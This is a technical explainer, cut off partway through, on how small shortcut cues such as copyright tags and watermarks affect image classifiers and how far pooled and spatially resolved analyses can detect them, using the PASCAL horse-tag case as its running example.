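# Small shortcut cues in image classifiers and what spatially pooled analysis can detect

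## What is a localized shortcut, and what does it test?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, having learned from a large collection of pictures that people have labelled. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that correctly labelled a photograph of a Ferrari as "car". Some horse pictures in the training data carried a small copyright tag, and when the researchers pasted a similar tag onto the Ferrari photograph, the output changed to "horse".

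The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the classifier is meant to recognise. Ordinary training doesn't steer a classifier away from such features, because it provides only pictures and labels, with no account of what makes a horse a horse. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in which they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but was reduced to guessing when the positions changed, so it had learned position rather than shape. The usual test on held-back pictures from the same collection could not reveal this, because classifying those pictures by position gives the same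 answers as classifying them by shape.

The literature has several names for the phenomenon. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, lists "spurious correlation", "confounder" and "Clever Hans behaviour", the last named after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioners' faces. Under the survey's definition, which is stricter than the one above, a spurious correlation is a property of the data and becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Calling the tag itself the shortcut is more convenient, but the stricter definition helps avoid the mistake of assuming that a classifier uses a tag just because the tag predicts the label in the data.

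The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Waterbirds do appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of where the pictures came from. Tags and watermarks are usually accidents too, and they tend to be small. A shortcut that occupies only a small part of the image, such as a tag, a watermark or a metal marker on an X-ray, is a localized cue. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) contrasts medical shortcuts that have a definite place, such as band-aids and rulers in skin photographs, with those that have none, such as slight shifts in colour or brightness between scanners. The boundary is a matter of degree, since the water behind a bird also has a place but covers a very large area.

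### From image to class scores

The size of a cue might matter because of how a convolutional neural network processes an image. Most of the cases that follow involve this kind of classifier, but the Ferrari classifier was built on an older technique called Fisher vectors.

A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the values underneath, adds up the products, and typically sets negative sums to zero. The layer runs many filters this way, and the next layer does the same to their outputs. A channel is one of the resulting feature detectors, and it gives one activation value at each image position. Training sets the weights, so nobody decides in advance what a channel will respond to. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures a layer's activations as a cube, with image positions along two axes and channels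 along the third. In the article's example network, early layers respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. Several channels respond to dogs' floppy ears, each to a slightly different droop or length.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced the ResNet family of networks and gives their dimensions. (The paper's "shortcut connections" are part of the network architecture and are unrelated to the shortcuts discussed here.) The 50-layer version takes a 224×224-pixel picture and reduces it in stages to 112×112 positions, then 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and finally 7×7, with 2,048 channels at the last stage. These final activations before pooling are the feature grid. Each of its 49 positions has a vector of 2,048 channel values, for a total of about 100,000 numbers per picture. Each position corresponds to a square of about 32×32 pixels, but its values also depend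 on surrounding pixels because the filters combine neighbouring positions at successive layers.

Global average pooling then replaces each channel's 49 values with their mean, leaving 2,048 numbers. For each of 1,000 categories, the final layer multiplies every channel's mean by a learned weight. The sum of these products, plus a constant, is the class score. The standard softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

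*Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) proposed this kind of pooling to replace the larger final layers that most networks used at the time. Averaging has no weights to fit, so it cannot overfit. It also "sums out the spatial information", so the output depends less on where an object is in the picture. In that design each category had its own channel, whereas in ResNets the categories share channels, which is one reason a channel's role is often hard to identify.

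The same description covers many vision transformers, newer networks that cut the picture into patches and keep one vector for each. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) treats both kinds of grid alike but warns that patches in a transformer exchange information across the whole picture, so the vector at one position may contain information about an object elsewhere.

### Pooled and spatially resolved analysis

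An analyst can study such a network before or after the averaging. A pooled analysis uses only one number per channel and image, or statistics of such numbers. Suppose an auditor picks one of the 2,048 channels, computes its mean over the 49 positions for every picture in a collection, and ranks the pictures by the result. If nearly all the top-ranked pictures carry a watermark, she has evidence that the channel may respond to watermarks. The ranking was pooled, but she recognised the watermark by looking at whole pictures with their spatial detail intact, so the averages should not be credited with that step.

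Pooling can also summarize each channel by its maximum over the positions instead of its mean, as Pahde and colleagues do. A maximum preserves a strong response at a single position in full, while a mean dilutes it, so success with maxima is weak evidence for a claim about means.

A spatially resolved analysis keeps track of which image position each value belongs to. Its most familiar product is the heatmap, which scores each image position for its contribution to a prediction and is usually drawn as colours over the picture. Heatmaps can be computed in many ways. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that weights the channel values at each position in the feature grid by the final layer's weights for the chosen category, adds them up, and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues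 used a method that distributes the output backwards, layer by layer, until every input value has a share. If the heatmap for "horse" is bright over a line of text in the corner and dark over the animal, the auditor knows to investigate the text.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes both heatmaps and channel scores as "extremely lossy". A heatmap sums over all channels, so it shows a location but not which detectors responded there. A channel score identifies the detector but loses the location, because it sums over all positions.

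Averaging over positions also differs from averaging over images. A channel's mean over 49 positions still gives a separate number for each picture, so a few odd pictures can stand out. Averaging over images merges the pictures, and analysts can do this to heatmaps too. In an example from Lapuschkin and colleagues, the wheelhouse matters most for the category "ship" in one picture and the sails or the bow in another, yet the average of all the heatmaps marks only the centre of the image. A tag in the same corner of most pictures would still show in the average heatmap, but one that moved about, or appeared on one picture in a hundred, would fade from it even without pooling over positions. When a summary of a whole category misses a cue, either kind of averaging may be the cause.

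### Why a small mark is a good test

Analysts like pooled summaries because they contain fewer numbers to inspect and can be compared across images even when the objects are in different places. If these averages over positions are enough to interpret a classifier, they should reveal when it depends on a small mark.

Channel means arguably must reflect any tag that changes the classifier's prediction. In a network of the kind described above, the final layer receives only the pooled vector, so a tag can affect the class scores only through the channel means. If adding a tag changes the prediction from "car" to "horse", the means must have changed.

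A change can be present in the 2,048 channel means without being recognisable there. A response at one of the 49 positions has a weight of 1/49 in its channel's mean, which also includes the channel's responses to the rest of the image. Karjauv notes that averaging with weak or competing responses elsewhere can reduce a small object's effect on the class score. Pahde and colleagues list two standard criticisms of channels as detectors, that several may respond to the same thing and that one may respond to several unrelated things. A raised mean might therefore come from a watermark in the corner or from a texture spread thinly over the whole image.

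Localized cues test whether spatially pooled analysis can detect a signal that averaging dilutes. A shift in brightness would be a much easier test because it affects every position, so averaging would dilute it little.

### Flag, name, locate, confirm

"Expose" could refer to at least four tasks in an audit of a classifier. Flagging means noticing an anomaly, for example that accuracy drops on pictures from a new hospital, or that some pictures in a category have channel means unlike the others. Naming means saying what the cue is, such as a copyright tag or a ruler. Locating means saying where in the picture the cue is. Confirming means showing that the prediction depends on it.

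A method can do one of these tasks well and be useless for another. The drop in accuracy shows that there is a problem but not what it is. A heatmap can show where a cue is without identifying it. If the bright patch covers the spot where a band-aid overlaps the edge of a mole, the classifier could be using the band-aid, its colour or the skin beside it. Similarly, *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) presents a technique that produces a relevance score and a separate heatmap for each channel, but acknowledges that the two together still do not fully answer which concept the channel encodes. Someone has to look at examples and name the concept. Conversely, a pooled ranking may lead an auditor to the word "watermark" without showing where the watermark is.

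Confirmation needs an intervention, because the other three tasks can all succeed on a cue that makes no difference to the output. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a measure for it, the spurious score. Take pictures that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to category *j*, the category that goes with the cue in the training data. Add the cue to each of them. The score is the share that the model now assigns to *j*:

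P(prediction with the cue added = *j* | prediction without the cue ≠ *j*)

If 180 out of 200 such X-rays switch category when someone pastes a hospital tag onto them, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treat a model as dependent on a cue when the score exceeds 0.85, and as normal when it stays below 0.1 for every category and every cue they test. Because a highlighted region does not by itself prove dependence, they also devised a "false alarm measure", which captures how closely an explanation of a normal model resembles one of a dependent model when both models are given a picture containing the tag.

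The spurious score counts only complete changes of category, so a cue that pushes the class score halfway towards "horse" does not affect it. The reverse experiment, removing the cue, can mislead because, as Pahde and colleagues warn, masking an artifact may also remove important information. Researchers also need some idea of what a cue is before they can paste it in.

### Unknown and suspected cues

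The difficulty of the four tasks depends heavily on what the auditor knows at the start. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a network trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag she has never heard of, so she has to search without knowing what the cue is.

A colleague who already suspected the tag would have a much easier job. He could collect X-rays with and without it, look for channels whose means differ between the two groups, compute heatmaps for tagged X-rays only, and paste the tag onto clean ones. Each step of this probe depends on already suspecting a particular cue. The practical advice that Adebayo and colleagues give for heatmaps does too. To confirm reliance on a visible cue, the practitioner needs pictures that contain it and must compute the map for the category that goes with it. The engineer knows neither the cue nor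 the category. She may not even have a tagged X-ray among her test pictures, in which case she can only hope that the network's explanations look strange on ordinary ones. With a general-purpose network of the size described above, she would also face 2,048 channels and 1,000 categories, or about two million channel-category pairs, any of which might involve a shortcut.

In hindsight, it is easy to confuse finding a known shortcut with discovering an unknown one. Once somebody has reported a watermark, an analyst can separate the images that contain it from those that don't and pick out the channel whose mean rises the most. Before the report, that channel was one of 2,048, with no label to identify it.

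## What does averaging over positions keep, and what does it lose?

In a classifier that ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, the class score equals the average of 49 local scores, one for each position in the feature grid. This equality determines what an analyst can and cannot recover from channel means.

To derive it, write h(i,k) for the value of channel k at position i, w(k) for the weight that the final layer gives channel k for the category "horse", and b for the constant. The network averages each channel over the positions and then takes the weighted sum:

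score = b + Σₖ w(k) · [(1/49) Σᵢ h(i,k)]

The order of addition makes no difference to a total, so the sum over positions can move to the outside. The constant can move inside it, because the average of 49 copies of b is b:

score = (1/49) Σᵢ [b + Σₖ w(k) · h(i,k)]

The expression in brackets is the output that the final layer would give if it received only the vector at position i. Karjauv uses the identity to describe these classifiers as multiple-instance learners, which learn from labels on whole bags of items without a label for any single item. Here the image is the bag and the positions are the items.

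The contributions to a class score form a table with 49 rows, one for each position, and 2,048 columns, one for each channel. Each entry is w(k) · h(i,k) / 49, and the class score is the sum of all the entries plus the constant. Each column total is one channel's contribution, which an analyst can also get from pooled data by multiplying the channel's mean by its weight. Each row total is one position's contribution. The column totals and the row totals add up to exactly the same sum, but the column totals don't determine the row totals.

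Class activation mapping, the heatmap method of Zhou and colleagues, plots the row totals. It uses sums instead of means and leaves out the constant, but these changes only rescale and shift the map, so its pattern stays the same. Draelos and Carin (2020) prove in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that two later methods, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, give the same map for this kind of network when applied to its last convolutional layer. A class activation map covers one category, while Karjauv's "dense readout" computes the local scores for all 1,000 categories at once, which would help an auditor who doesn't know which category a cue goes with.

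The column totals also show why a tag that changes the prediction must change the pooled vector. The change in the score is the sum of the changes in the channel means, each multiplied by its weight. But a tag can change the pooled vector without changing the prediction, if it shifts channels whose weights are close to zero or several channels whose effects cancel.

However, many different grids have the same means. Shuffling the 49 vectors among the positions doesn't change the means, and neither does spreading one strong response evenly across all positions. Averaging therefore loses where a response occurs and how concentrated it is.

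### Two channels with the same mean

Suppose channel A responds to a tag and fires at 9.8 in the two cells the tag covers and at 0 in the other 47. Channel B responds to a faint texture and fires at 0.4 in all 49 cells. A's mean is 2 × 9.8 / 49 = 0.4, the same as B's. If both channels have a weight of 3 for "horse", each adds 1.2 to the class score, so switching off either one would lower the score by 1.2.

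An analyst who has only the means cannot tell A and B apart. Their maxima are different, at 9.8 for A and 0.4 for B. On a map of local scores, A contributes 3 × 9.8 = 29.4 in each of its two cells and nothing elsewhere, while B contributes 1.2 in every cell.

Averaging dilutes a small cue for the classifier as much as for the analyst. To add 1.2 to the class score from two cells, the tag must contribute 29.4 locally in each. A small cue that matters to the prediction must therefore be strong locally, and its trace in the pooled vector adds as much to the score as that of a widespread feature with the same effect.

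If the tag occurs in only 20% of the pictures in the class, about the share of horse pictures with a copyright tag in the best-known case, A's mean over the whole class falls to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, while B's stays at 0.4. In a ranking of channels by their average contribution to "horse", B would appear five times as important as A. Averaging over images obscures the tag, which is still detectable after averaging over positions alone. A's mean over positions is 0.4 in each tagged picture and 0 in the rest, so an analyst who sorted the pictures by this mean would find every tagged picture at the top.

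### When ordinary variation hides a cue

The example favors pooled analysis because A does not respond to untagged pictures. A real channel usually responds to other things too, so its mean varies from picture to picture whether or not there is a tag. Boureau, Ponce and LeCun (2010), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition*, treat separating two groups of pictures as a problem of signal and noise. The groups are easy to separate when the distance between their means is large relative to the standard deviations within them.

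Suppose that A's value at each position varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 1, for reasons unrelated to the tag. The tag still adds 9.8 in each of two cells, which raises the mean over the 49 positions by 0.4. If the positions vary independently, averaging divides the standard deviation by 7, to about 0.14, and the tag's shift is 2.8 standard deviations. If the values at all positions rise and fall together, as they might when a texture fills the frame, averaging doesn't reduce the variation, and the shift is only 0.4 standard deviations.

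The difference can be measured by the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random picture with the cue above a random picture without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the variation is normally distributed, the AUC of A's mean is about 0.98 when the positions vary independently and about 0.61 when they move together. At 0.61, the top of the ranking would contain many untagged pictures, and an auditor scrolling through it might well miss the tag. Real channels probably fall between these extremes. Boureau and colleagues assume independence in their model but call the assumption "clearly false", because nearby image features are strongly correlated.

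The classifier adds up all the channels, which gives it an advantage over an analyst who inspects them one by one. If a tag shifts 20 channels by 0.4 standard deviations each, and the channels otherwise vary independently, their sum shifts by about 1.8 of its own standard deviations. The classifier could therefore depend on a tag that the analyst can't detect from any single channel mean.

Classifiers can also fail to learn a cue if it is too small. In *Needles in Haystacks*, Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019) trained networks to say whether a picture full of handwritten digits contained a 3. They kept the digits at 28×28 pixels and enlarged the canvas, so that the 3 covered between 19.1% and 0.075% of the picture. With about 11,000 training pictures, the best networks reached reasonable accuracy only when the digit covered more than 0.3% of the picture, and the amount of training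 data they needed rose quickly as the digit shrank. On a 224×224-pixel photograph, 0.3% is a square about 12 pixels wide. The threshold may differ for tags and watermarks, which may look like nothing else in the photograph, whereas the 3 appeared among up to 400 other digits.

### What a maximum changes

Taking each channel's maximum instead of its mean preserves the concentration of a response but still loses its position. For channel A with the variation described above, the maximum is about 10 in a tagged picture. In an untagged picture it averages about 2.2 if the positions vary independently and about 0 if they move together. The maxima for tagged and untagged pictures hardly overlap in either case, including the one where the mean barely separated them.

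The figure of 2.2 arises because a maximum selects the largest of 49 random fluctuations. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that random noise with a mean of zero cannot lower a maximum on average. The error is smallest when one position stands far above the rest, as it would with a strongly detected tag, because the error then approaches the error at that position alone.

The maximum works less well when a channel sometimes fires on ordinary material. Boureau and colleagues analyse features that are either on or off at each position. If a feature is on with probability α at each of P positions, its average has an expected value of α, while its maximum is on with probability 1 − (1 − α)^P. If there are 49 positions, and a feature is on at 4% of them (about two cells) in tagged pictures and 0.1% in untagged ones, the maximum is on in 86% of tagged pictures and 5% of untagged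 ones. The difference between the group means, divided by the sum of their standard deviations, is 1.5 for the maximum and 1.2 for the average. If the rate in untagged pictures rises to 1%, the maximum is falsely on in 39% of them, and the average becomes the better detector, with a ratio of 0.7 compared with 0.6 for the maximum.

Averages sometimes did better than maxima in their experiments. With 256 on-off features pooled over the whole picture, averages gave 69.8% accuracy on a set of scene photographs and maxima gave 63.5%. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, averages gave 32.4% and maxima 31.7%. Brothers (2025), in *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs*, reaches a similar conclusion for vectors. An average preserves the relevant information best only if every vector is relevant or the irrelevant vectors happen to have the same mean as the relevant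 ones. A maximum does so only if exactly one vector is relevant and it has the highest value in every channel. In his tests on sets of 128 vectors, networks with average pooling got worse as the relevant vectors became rarer, and networks with max pooling did best relative to the others when relevant vectors were rarest.

Pawlowski and colleagues also found that max pooling worked best for the smallest digits. On microscope images of tissue, however, averaging and a learned weighting worked best for the smallest lesions. The researchers think this may be because the dataset was small.

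These experiments mostly compare networks trained with different kinds of pooling, and the choice affects what a network learns. Zhou and colleagues argue that averaging encourages a network to find every part of an object, because each inactive position lowers the result, while taking the maximum encourages it to find one telling part. They trained the same architecture, GoogLeNet, both ways. Classification errors were about equal, at 35.0% for the average and 35.6% for the maximum. When the network also had to draw a box around the object, with five guesses allowed, the errors were 43.0% for the average and 45.3% for the maximum.

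An auditor can compute each channel's maximum even if the network was trained with averaging, though the class score never uses it. The maximum can reveal an unusually strong local response, but that response affects the score only through the channel's mean.

### Local scores in trained classifiers

Karjauv tested whether ordinary classifiers retain local evidence that averaging conceals. The five networks tested were already trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Three were convolutional (EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt), one was a transformer (Swin), and one (MaxViT) combined convolution with attention, the mechanism transformers use to pass information between positions. All five end in global average pooling. Karjauv applied each network's final layer, without retraining, to every cell of its 7×7 grid.

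The most striking results come from ImageNet-A, a benchmark of unaltered photographs that standard classifiers misclassify. For each network, the table gives the percentage of pictures in which the true category had the highest overall score, the percentage in which it was among the top five, and the percentage in which it had the highest local score in at least one cell.

| Network | Correct for whole picture | Among top five for whole picture | Correct in at least one cell |
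|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 3.8 | 16.6 | 30.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.2 | 24.8 | 38.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 17.9 | 43.9 | 51.9 |
| Swin | 18.0 | 42.9 | 51.1 |
| MaxViT | 23.3 | 49.2 | 56.9 |

Karjauv concludes that many of the failures arise during averaging, while evidence for the right category is still present in the grid. But the measure is lenient, because it requires only one correct cell out of 49, which gives a network up to 49 guesses. ImageNet-A also has no boxes around its objects, so the correct cell need not be on the object. And the networks have no "background" category, so they must assign some other category to every patch of sky or grass. The top-five column partly accounts for the multiple guesses, and it narrows the gap from roughly 27–34 percentage points to 8–14. Averaging seems to suppress local evidence, but probably less than the headline comparison implies.

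In a controlled experiment, Karjauv trained a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, on pictures that each contained three to five different geometric figures. Each picture had a label for only one figure, chosen at random. Nothing in the picture indicated which one, so the network's accuracy on whole pictures stayed near 26%, the rate expected from naming any one of the visible figures. Its predictions for individual cells named a figure that was actually there 94% of the time. The network had learned to recognise each figure locally even though it was trained only through the average.

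This suggests that auditors could use local scores to find cues that are too weak to change the classifier's output. For example, a tag could make "horse" the top category in two cells while the rest of the grid keeps the overall prediction at "car". The local scores would reveal the tag, which a test for changed predictions would miss.

The location of a high score is less reliable in networks with attention. On ordinary ImageNet pictures with boxes around the objects, Karjauv counted how often at least one cell outside the box gave the true category its highest score. This happened in 89.2% of pictures for Swin and 90.3% for MaxViT, against 34.5% to 55.3% for the convolutional networks. After Karjauv covered the object, the figures fell to 35.8% for Swin, 37.9% for MaxViT, and between 24.6% and 34.7% for the convolutional networks. Much of the evidence in Swin's and MaxViT's background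 cells evidently came from the object. Attention could spread the evidence for a tag across the grid in the same way. That would make the tag's heatmap harder to read, and could also make the tag's response less concentrated, reducing the difference between its mean and its maximum.

Karjauv also shows how a search could begin when the cue isn't known in advance. The encoder of PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and text, produced a vector for each cell of each image in a collection of chest X-rays. A standard method then plotted the vectors in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. Annotation arrows formed a separate cluster, and selecting a point in it identified an arrow in a particular X-ray and similar patches in others. Karjauv doesn't plot pooled vectors the same way, so the demonstration doesn't establish that pooling would have hidden the arrows. It also doesn't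 test whether any diagnosis depends on them.

### Position can survive in the channels

Averaging ignores the order of the 49 vectors, but channel means can still contain information about position. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained a network to identify which square of an otherwise black grid contained a small photograph. The network's last step was global average pooling, with one channel per square. It was 100% accurate on 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 grids.

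This is compatible with the identity because shuffling the finished vectors leaves their means unchanged, while moving an object in the picture can change the vectors themselves. Convolutional networks usually add a border of zeros around each layer's input, and earlier work by members of the same group identified this border as a major source of information about position. A channel can come to respond only to objects on the left, so its mean will be high when an object is there.

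To check that the information lies in which channels are active, Islam and colleagues shuffled the pooled channels at random before a final linear layer. On the 7×7 grid, accuracy at naming the square fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with 2% for guessing. Accuracy at recognising the object fell much less, from about 82–83% to 66–71%.

A network trained to report positions will learn to encode them, so the more relevant experiment used a ResNet-18 trained only to classify ImageNet pictures. Islam and colleagues froze it and trained a single linear readout for position, which they applied to each cell and then averaged. By the identity, this is the same as a linear readout of the pooled vector. They could decode the small photograph's location from that vector, and, as before, shuffling the channels destroyed much of the information.

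They also showed that a network can rely on such channels, although this network labels every pixel of a street scene instead of classifying whole pictures. They ranked its 2,048 channels by how much each channel's mean changed when they flipped a picture left to right. Switching off the top 500 reduced a standard accuracy measure from 74.0% to 64.7%, while switching off 500 random channels reduced it to 70.5%.

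An auditor therefore can't assume that pooled data contain no trace of where a tag was. But to read that trace, Islam and colleagues needed training pictures with known positions, and their test pictures had one object on a black background. Their experiments don't address the harder question of whether this kind of readout could locate a small tag in a busy photograph.

### Where the identity fails

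The argument so far assumes that the final linear layer receives only the channel means. Older networks often flatten the grid instead and give each of its roughly 100,000 values a separate weight in the final layer. Draelos and Carin show that the score of a network with one such layer still splits exactly by position, and their HiResCAM method maps that split. But the channel means no longer determine the score. If channel A has positive weights on the left of the grid and negative ones on the right, moving the tag across the picture reverses its effect on the score while A's mean stays at 0.4. Grad-CAM averages the weights over positions before applying them, so in these networks it can highlight places that did not raise the score.

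Other networks pass the average through several layers with nonlinear steps between them. Those layers receive only the pooled vector, so a cue must still change that vector to change the prediction, but the score is no longer an average of local scores. Karjauv compared the two designs in ResNet-18. Replacing the linear layer with a three-layer head raised accuracy slightly, from 70.5% to 71.4%, but lowered the share of object cells that received the right category from 52.8% to 16.3%. Karjauv suggests that the larger head may rely on combinations of features that occur together only after pooling. In a small transformer, the same change lowered the share only from 49.7% to 47.4%, perhaps because attention had already combined the features.

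Many vision transformers classify images using an extra vector, the class token, instead of an average of the patch vectors. The class token gathers information from the patches through attention and is the only input to the final classifier. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced this design for images, reports that averaging the patch vectors works about as well once the learning rate is adjusted. The choice matters more for interpretation, because a network with a class token does not use the mean of the final patch vectors to compute the score. A tag can therefore change the prediction without necessarily changing that mean.

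The evidence is mixed on how local those patch vectors remain. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) found that the last layer of a class-token network mixes its patches so thoroughly that the classifier, applied to a single patch vector, was right for 75.75% of pictures on average. But *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that patch vectors in such networks stay tied to their locations in the higher layers, and that classifiers trained on them one at a time did poorly. In that study, patches lost their clear link to a location in the networks trained with average pooling. An auditor would have to check the particular network before treating a patch vector as a description of its patch.

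Averages taken at earlier layers can also lose information that affects the prediction, even in a network that ends in pooling and a linear layer. The next convolution receives the full grid and can respond to how features are arranged. For example, rearranging the strokes that form letters into a meaningless pattern could change the prediction without changing any channel mean at the earlier layer.

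Overlapping receptive fields, the areas of the picture that influence each cell, cause a different problem. The identity remains exact, but a high score in a cell doesn't prove that the cause lies in the corresponding square of the picture. Karjauv found an example in a photograph of a garden spider on its web. When a mask covered the spider, several neighbouring cells in ResNet-50's grid switched from "spider web" to "garden spider". Karjauv then used an image generator to remove the spider, and the cells' top class was correctly "spider web". When the same mask covered the empty web, some of them switched to "garden spider" again. In this picture, at least, the switch was caused by the mask itself rather than by the network using the web as a stand-in for the missing spider, possibly because the neighbouring cells responded to the mask's edge.

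## How was the copyright tag on horse pictures found?

Heatmaps revealed the tag in *Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2016), a study meant to measure how much two types of classifier rely on an object's surroundings instead of the object. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 pictures labelled with 20 categories. A program had collected the pictures from Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), those of horses very often carried a watermark. Neither the benchmark's organisers nor its users noticed this for years.

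One of the two classifiers used Fisher vectors and the other was a neural network. Neither ends in global average pooling, so the rule that the class score equals the average of local scores doesn't directly apply to them. But the case is still relevant to pooled analysis because the Fisher vector classifier averages local features.

### Averaging within eight areas

A Fisher vector classifier describes a picture with hand-designed measurements instead of learned filters. It scales the picture to at most 480 pixels a side and converts it to grey. It then computes SIFT descriptors at closely spaced points. Each descriptor is a list of 128 numbers that record the edge directions in a small patch. The classifier repeats this for several patch sizes and reduces each descriptor to 80 numbers with a standard compression method.

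The classifier next compares every descriptor with a vocabulary of 256 typical patterns. This vocabulary is a Gaussian mixture model, whose bell-shaped clusters were fitted to the descriptors of the training pictures. For each cluster, the classifier records how strongly the descriptor belongs to it (1 number), how far the descriptor lies from its centre (80 numbers), and how the squared distances compare with the cluster's spread (80 numbers). That makes 161 numbers per cluster, or 41,216 per descriptor. Averaging these over all the descriptors in an area gives the area's Fisher vector.

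The classifier joins the Fisher vectors of eight areas (the whole picture, three strips and four quarters) into one list of about 330,000 numbers and normalises it. For each category, a linear classifier then turns the list into a score, as a network's final layer does with its channel means.

Like global average pooling, this averaging discards positions within each area. But the eight averages stay separate, so the bottom-left quarter, where the tags usually are, has its own numbers and weights. A tag that covers 1% of the picture covers 4% of that quarter, so averaging dilutes it less there. The normalisation also reduces the effect of dilution because it takes the square root of each value. When dilution cuts an average to a hundredth of its size, the square root falls only to a tenth of what it would have been.

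Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) suggest that the separate areas encouraged the classifier to use the tag, because it could give the most weight to the numbers that best predicted the label. They also note that the training set was small and lacked variety. Both explanations are plausible but were proposed after the fact. Training a version of the classifier on whole-picture averages alone could test the first.

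### Tracing the score back to pixels

To see which parts of a picture produced a score, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that distributes the output backwards through the layers. Each unit, meaning a single value in a layer, receives a share of the class score known as its relevance. If input i contributed z(i,j) to unit j, and unit j has relevance R(j), the input receives

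R(i) = Σⱼ [z(i,j) / Σₖ z(k,j)] · R(j)

where the sum over k covers all of unit j's inputs. For example, a unit with relevance 6 whose two inputs contributed 2 and 1 passes 4 to the first and 2 to the second. Each unit passes on exactly what it received, so the pixel values add up to the class score. In practice, positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, which makes the denominator tiny and the shares enormous. One version of the rule adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent this, so the total is then only approximately right.

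The 2016 study extended LRP to Fisher vectors in three stages. The first calculates how much each of the 330,000 numbers contributed to the score. The second divides each contribution among the averaged descriptors in proportion to what each one added. The third spreads each descriptor's relevance evenly over the pixels of its patch, which makes these heatmaps blurrier than the neural network's.

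To check the heatmaps, the researchers replaced regions of a picture with noise, starting with those the heatmap marked as most relevant. The classifier's score fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order. This supports the heatmaps in general, but it doesn't establish that they reliably expose small cues. Other researchers later tested that under controlled conditions.

### Equal accuracy from different evidence

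The two classifiers were almost equally good at finding horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with horses above pictures without them, was 80.45% for the Fisher vectors and 81.60% for the neural network. Averaged over all 20 categories, their scores were much further apart, at 59.99% and 72.12%.

However, the heatmaps differed. For one horse picture, the network's relevance was on the animal and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was almost entirely in the bottom-left corner. The researchers looked closely at that corner and saw a copyright tag, then found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse pictures. The tags appeared in both the training and test pictures, so using them improved the classifier's test score.

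The heatmap averaged over a sample of horse pictures was also bright in the bottom-left corner, because the tag was in nearly the same place each time. But a more compressed summary did not reveal the tag. The researchers divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the labelled object by the average inside it, then took the mean of this ratio for each category. For the Fisher vector classifier, the mean was 1.08 for boats, because the classifier relied on water, and 0.70 for aeroplanes, because it relied on sky. For horses it was only 0.40, the eighth highest of the 20 categories. The tag had little effect on this mean because it covered few of the pixels outside the horse and appeared in only a fifth of the horse pictures.

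Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the dependence on the tag by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output barely changed. In the classifier's heatmap, the relevance in the corner disappeared and the rest stayed the same. The Ferrari experiment did the reverse, adding the tag to a picture of a car. The researchers had placed the car on a lush green meadow, which may already have favoured "horse" in a classifier so dependent on context. These edits show that the tag can decide the output, but the researchers present them as individual examples and don't report the share of pictures that changed category. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score would measure that share.

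The network's resistance to the tag probably comes in large part from its training. The researchers started with a network trained on ImageNet, which includes the horse-like categories "zebra" and "sorrel", and then adapted it to the PASCAL categories. They used the 2012 edition of the benchmark for this, whereas the Fisher vector classifier was trained on the 2007 edition, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classifier type.

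Neural networks can learn the tag. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained a convolutional network, VGG16, on the 2007 pictures and applied a version of LRP that accounts for uncertainty in the network's weights. This version computes a heatmap for each of many plausible sets of weights, then takes a low percentile of the relevance values at each pixel. In one example picture, the tag had high relevance even at the 5th percentile, so nearly all the plausible networks used it. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) repeated the test and got similar results for the tag in one picture and a rider in another.

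*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) found the tag using a network trained for a different task, which was to treat ImageNet pictures as normal and PASCAL horse pictures as anomalous. The heatmaps gave high scores to the watermarks in some pictures and to bars and fences in others. The horses did not score highest in either case.

### Clustering heatmaps with SpRAy

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time takes too long for a large dataset. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps so that a person need look at only a few from each group. For the horse pictures in the test set, it works as follows:

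1. Compute a heatmap for "horse" for every picture.
2. Reduce each heatmap to a 20×20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell. This also gives pictures of different shapes the same format.
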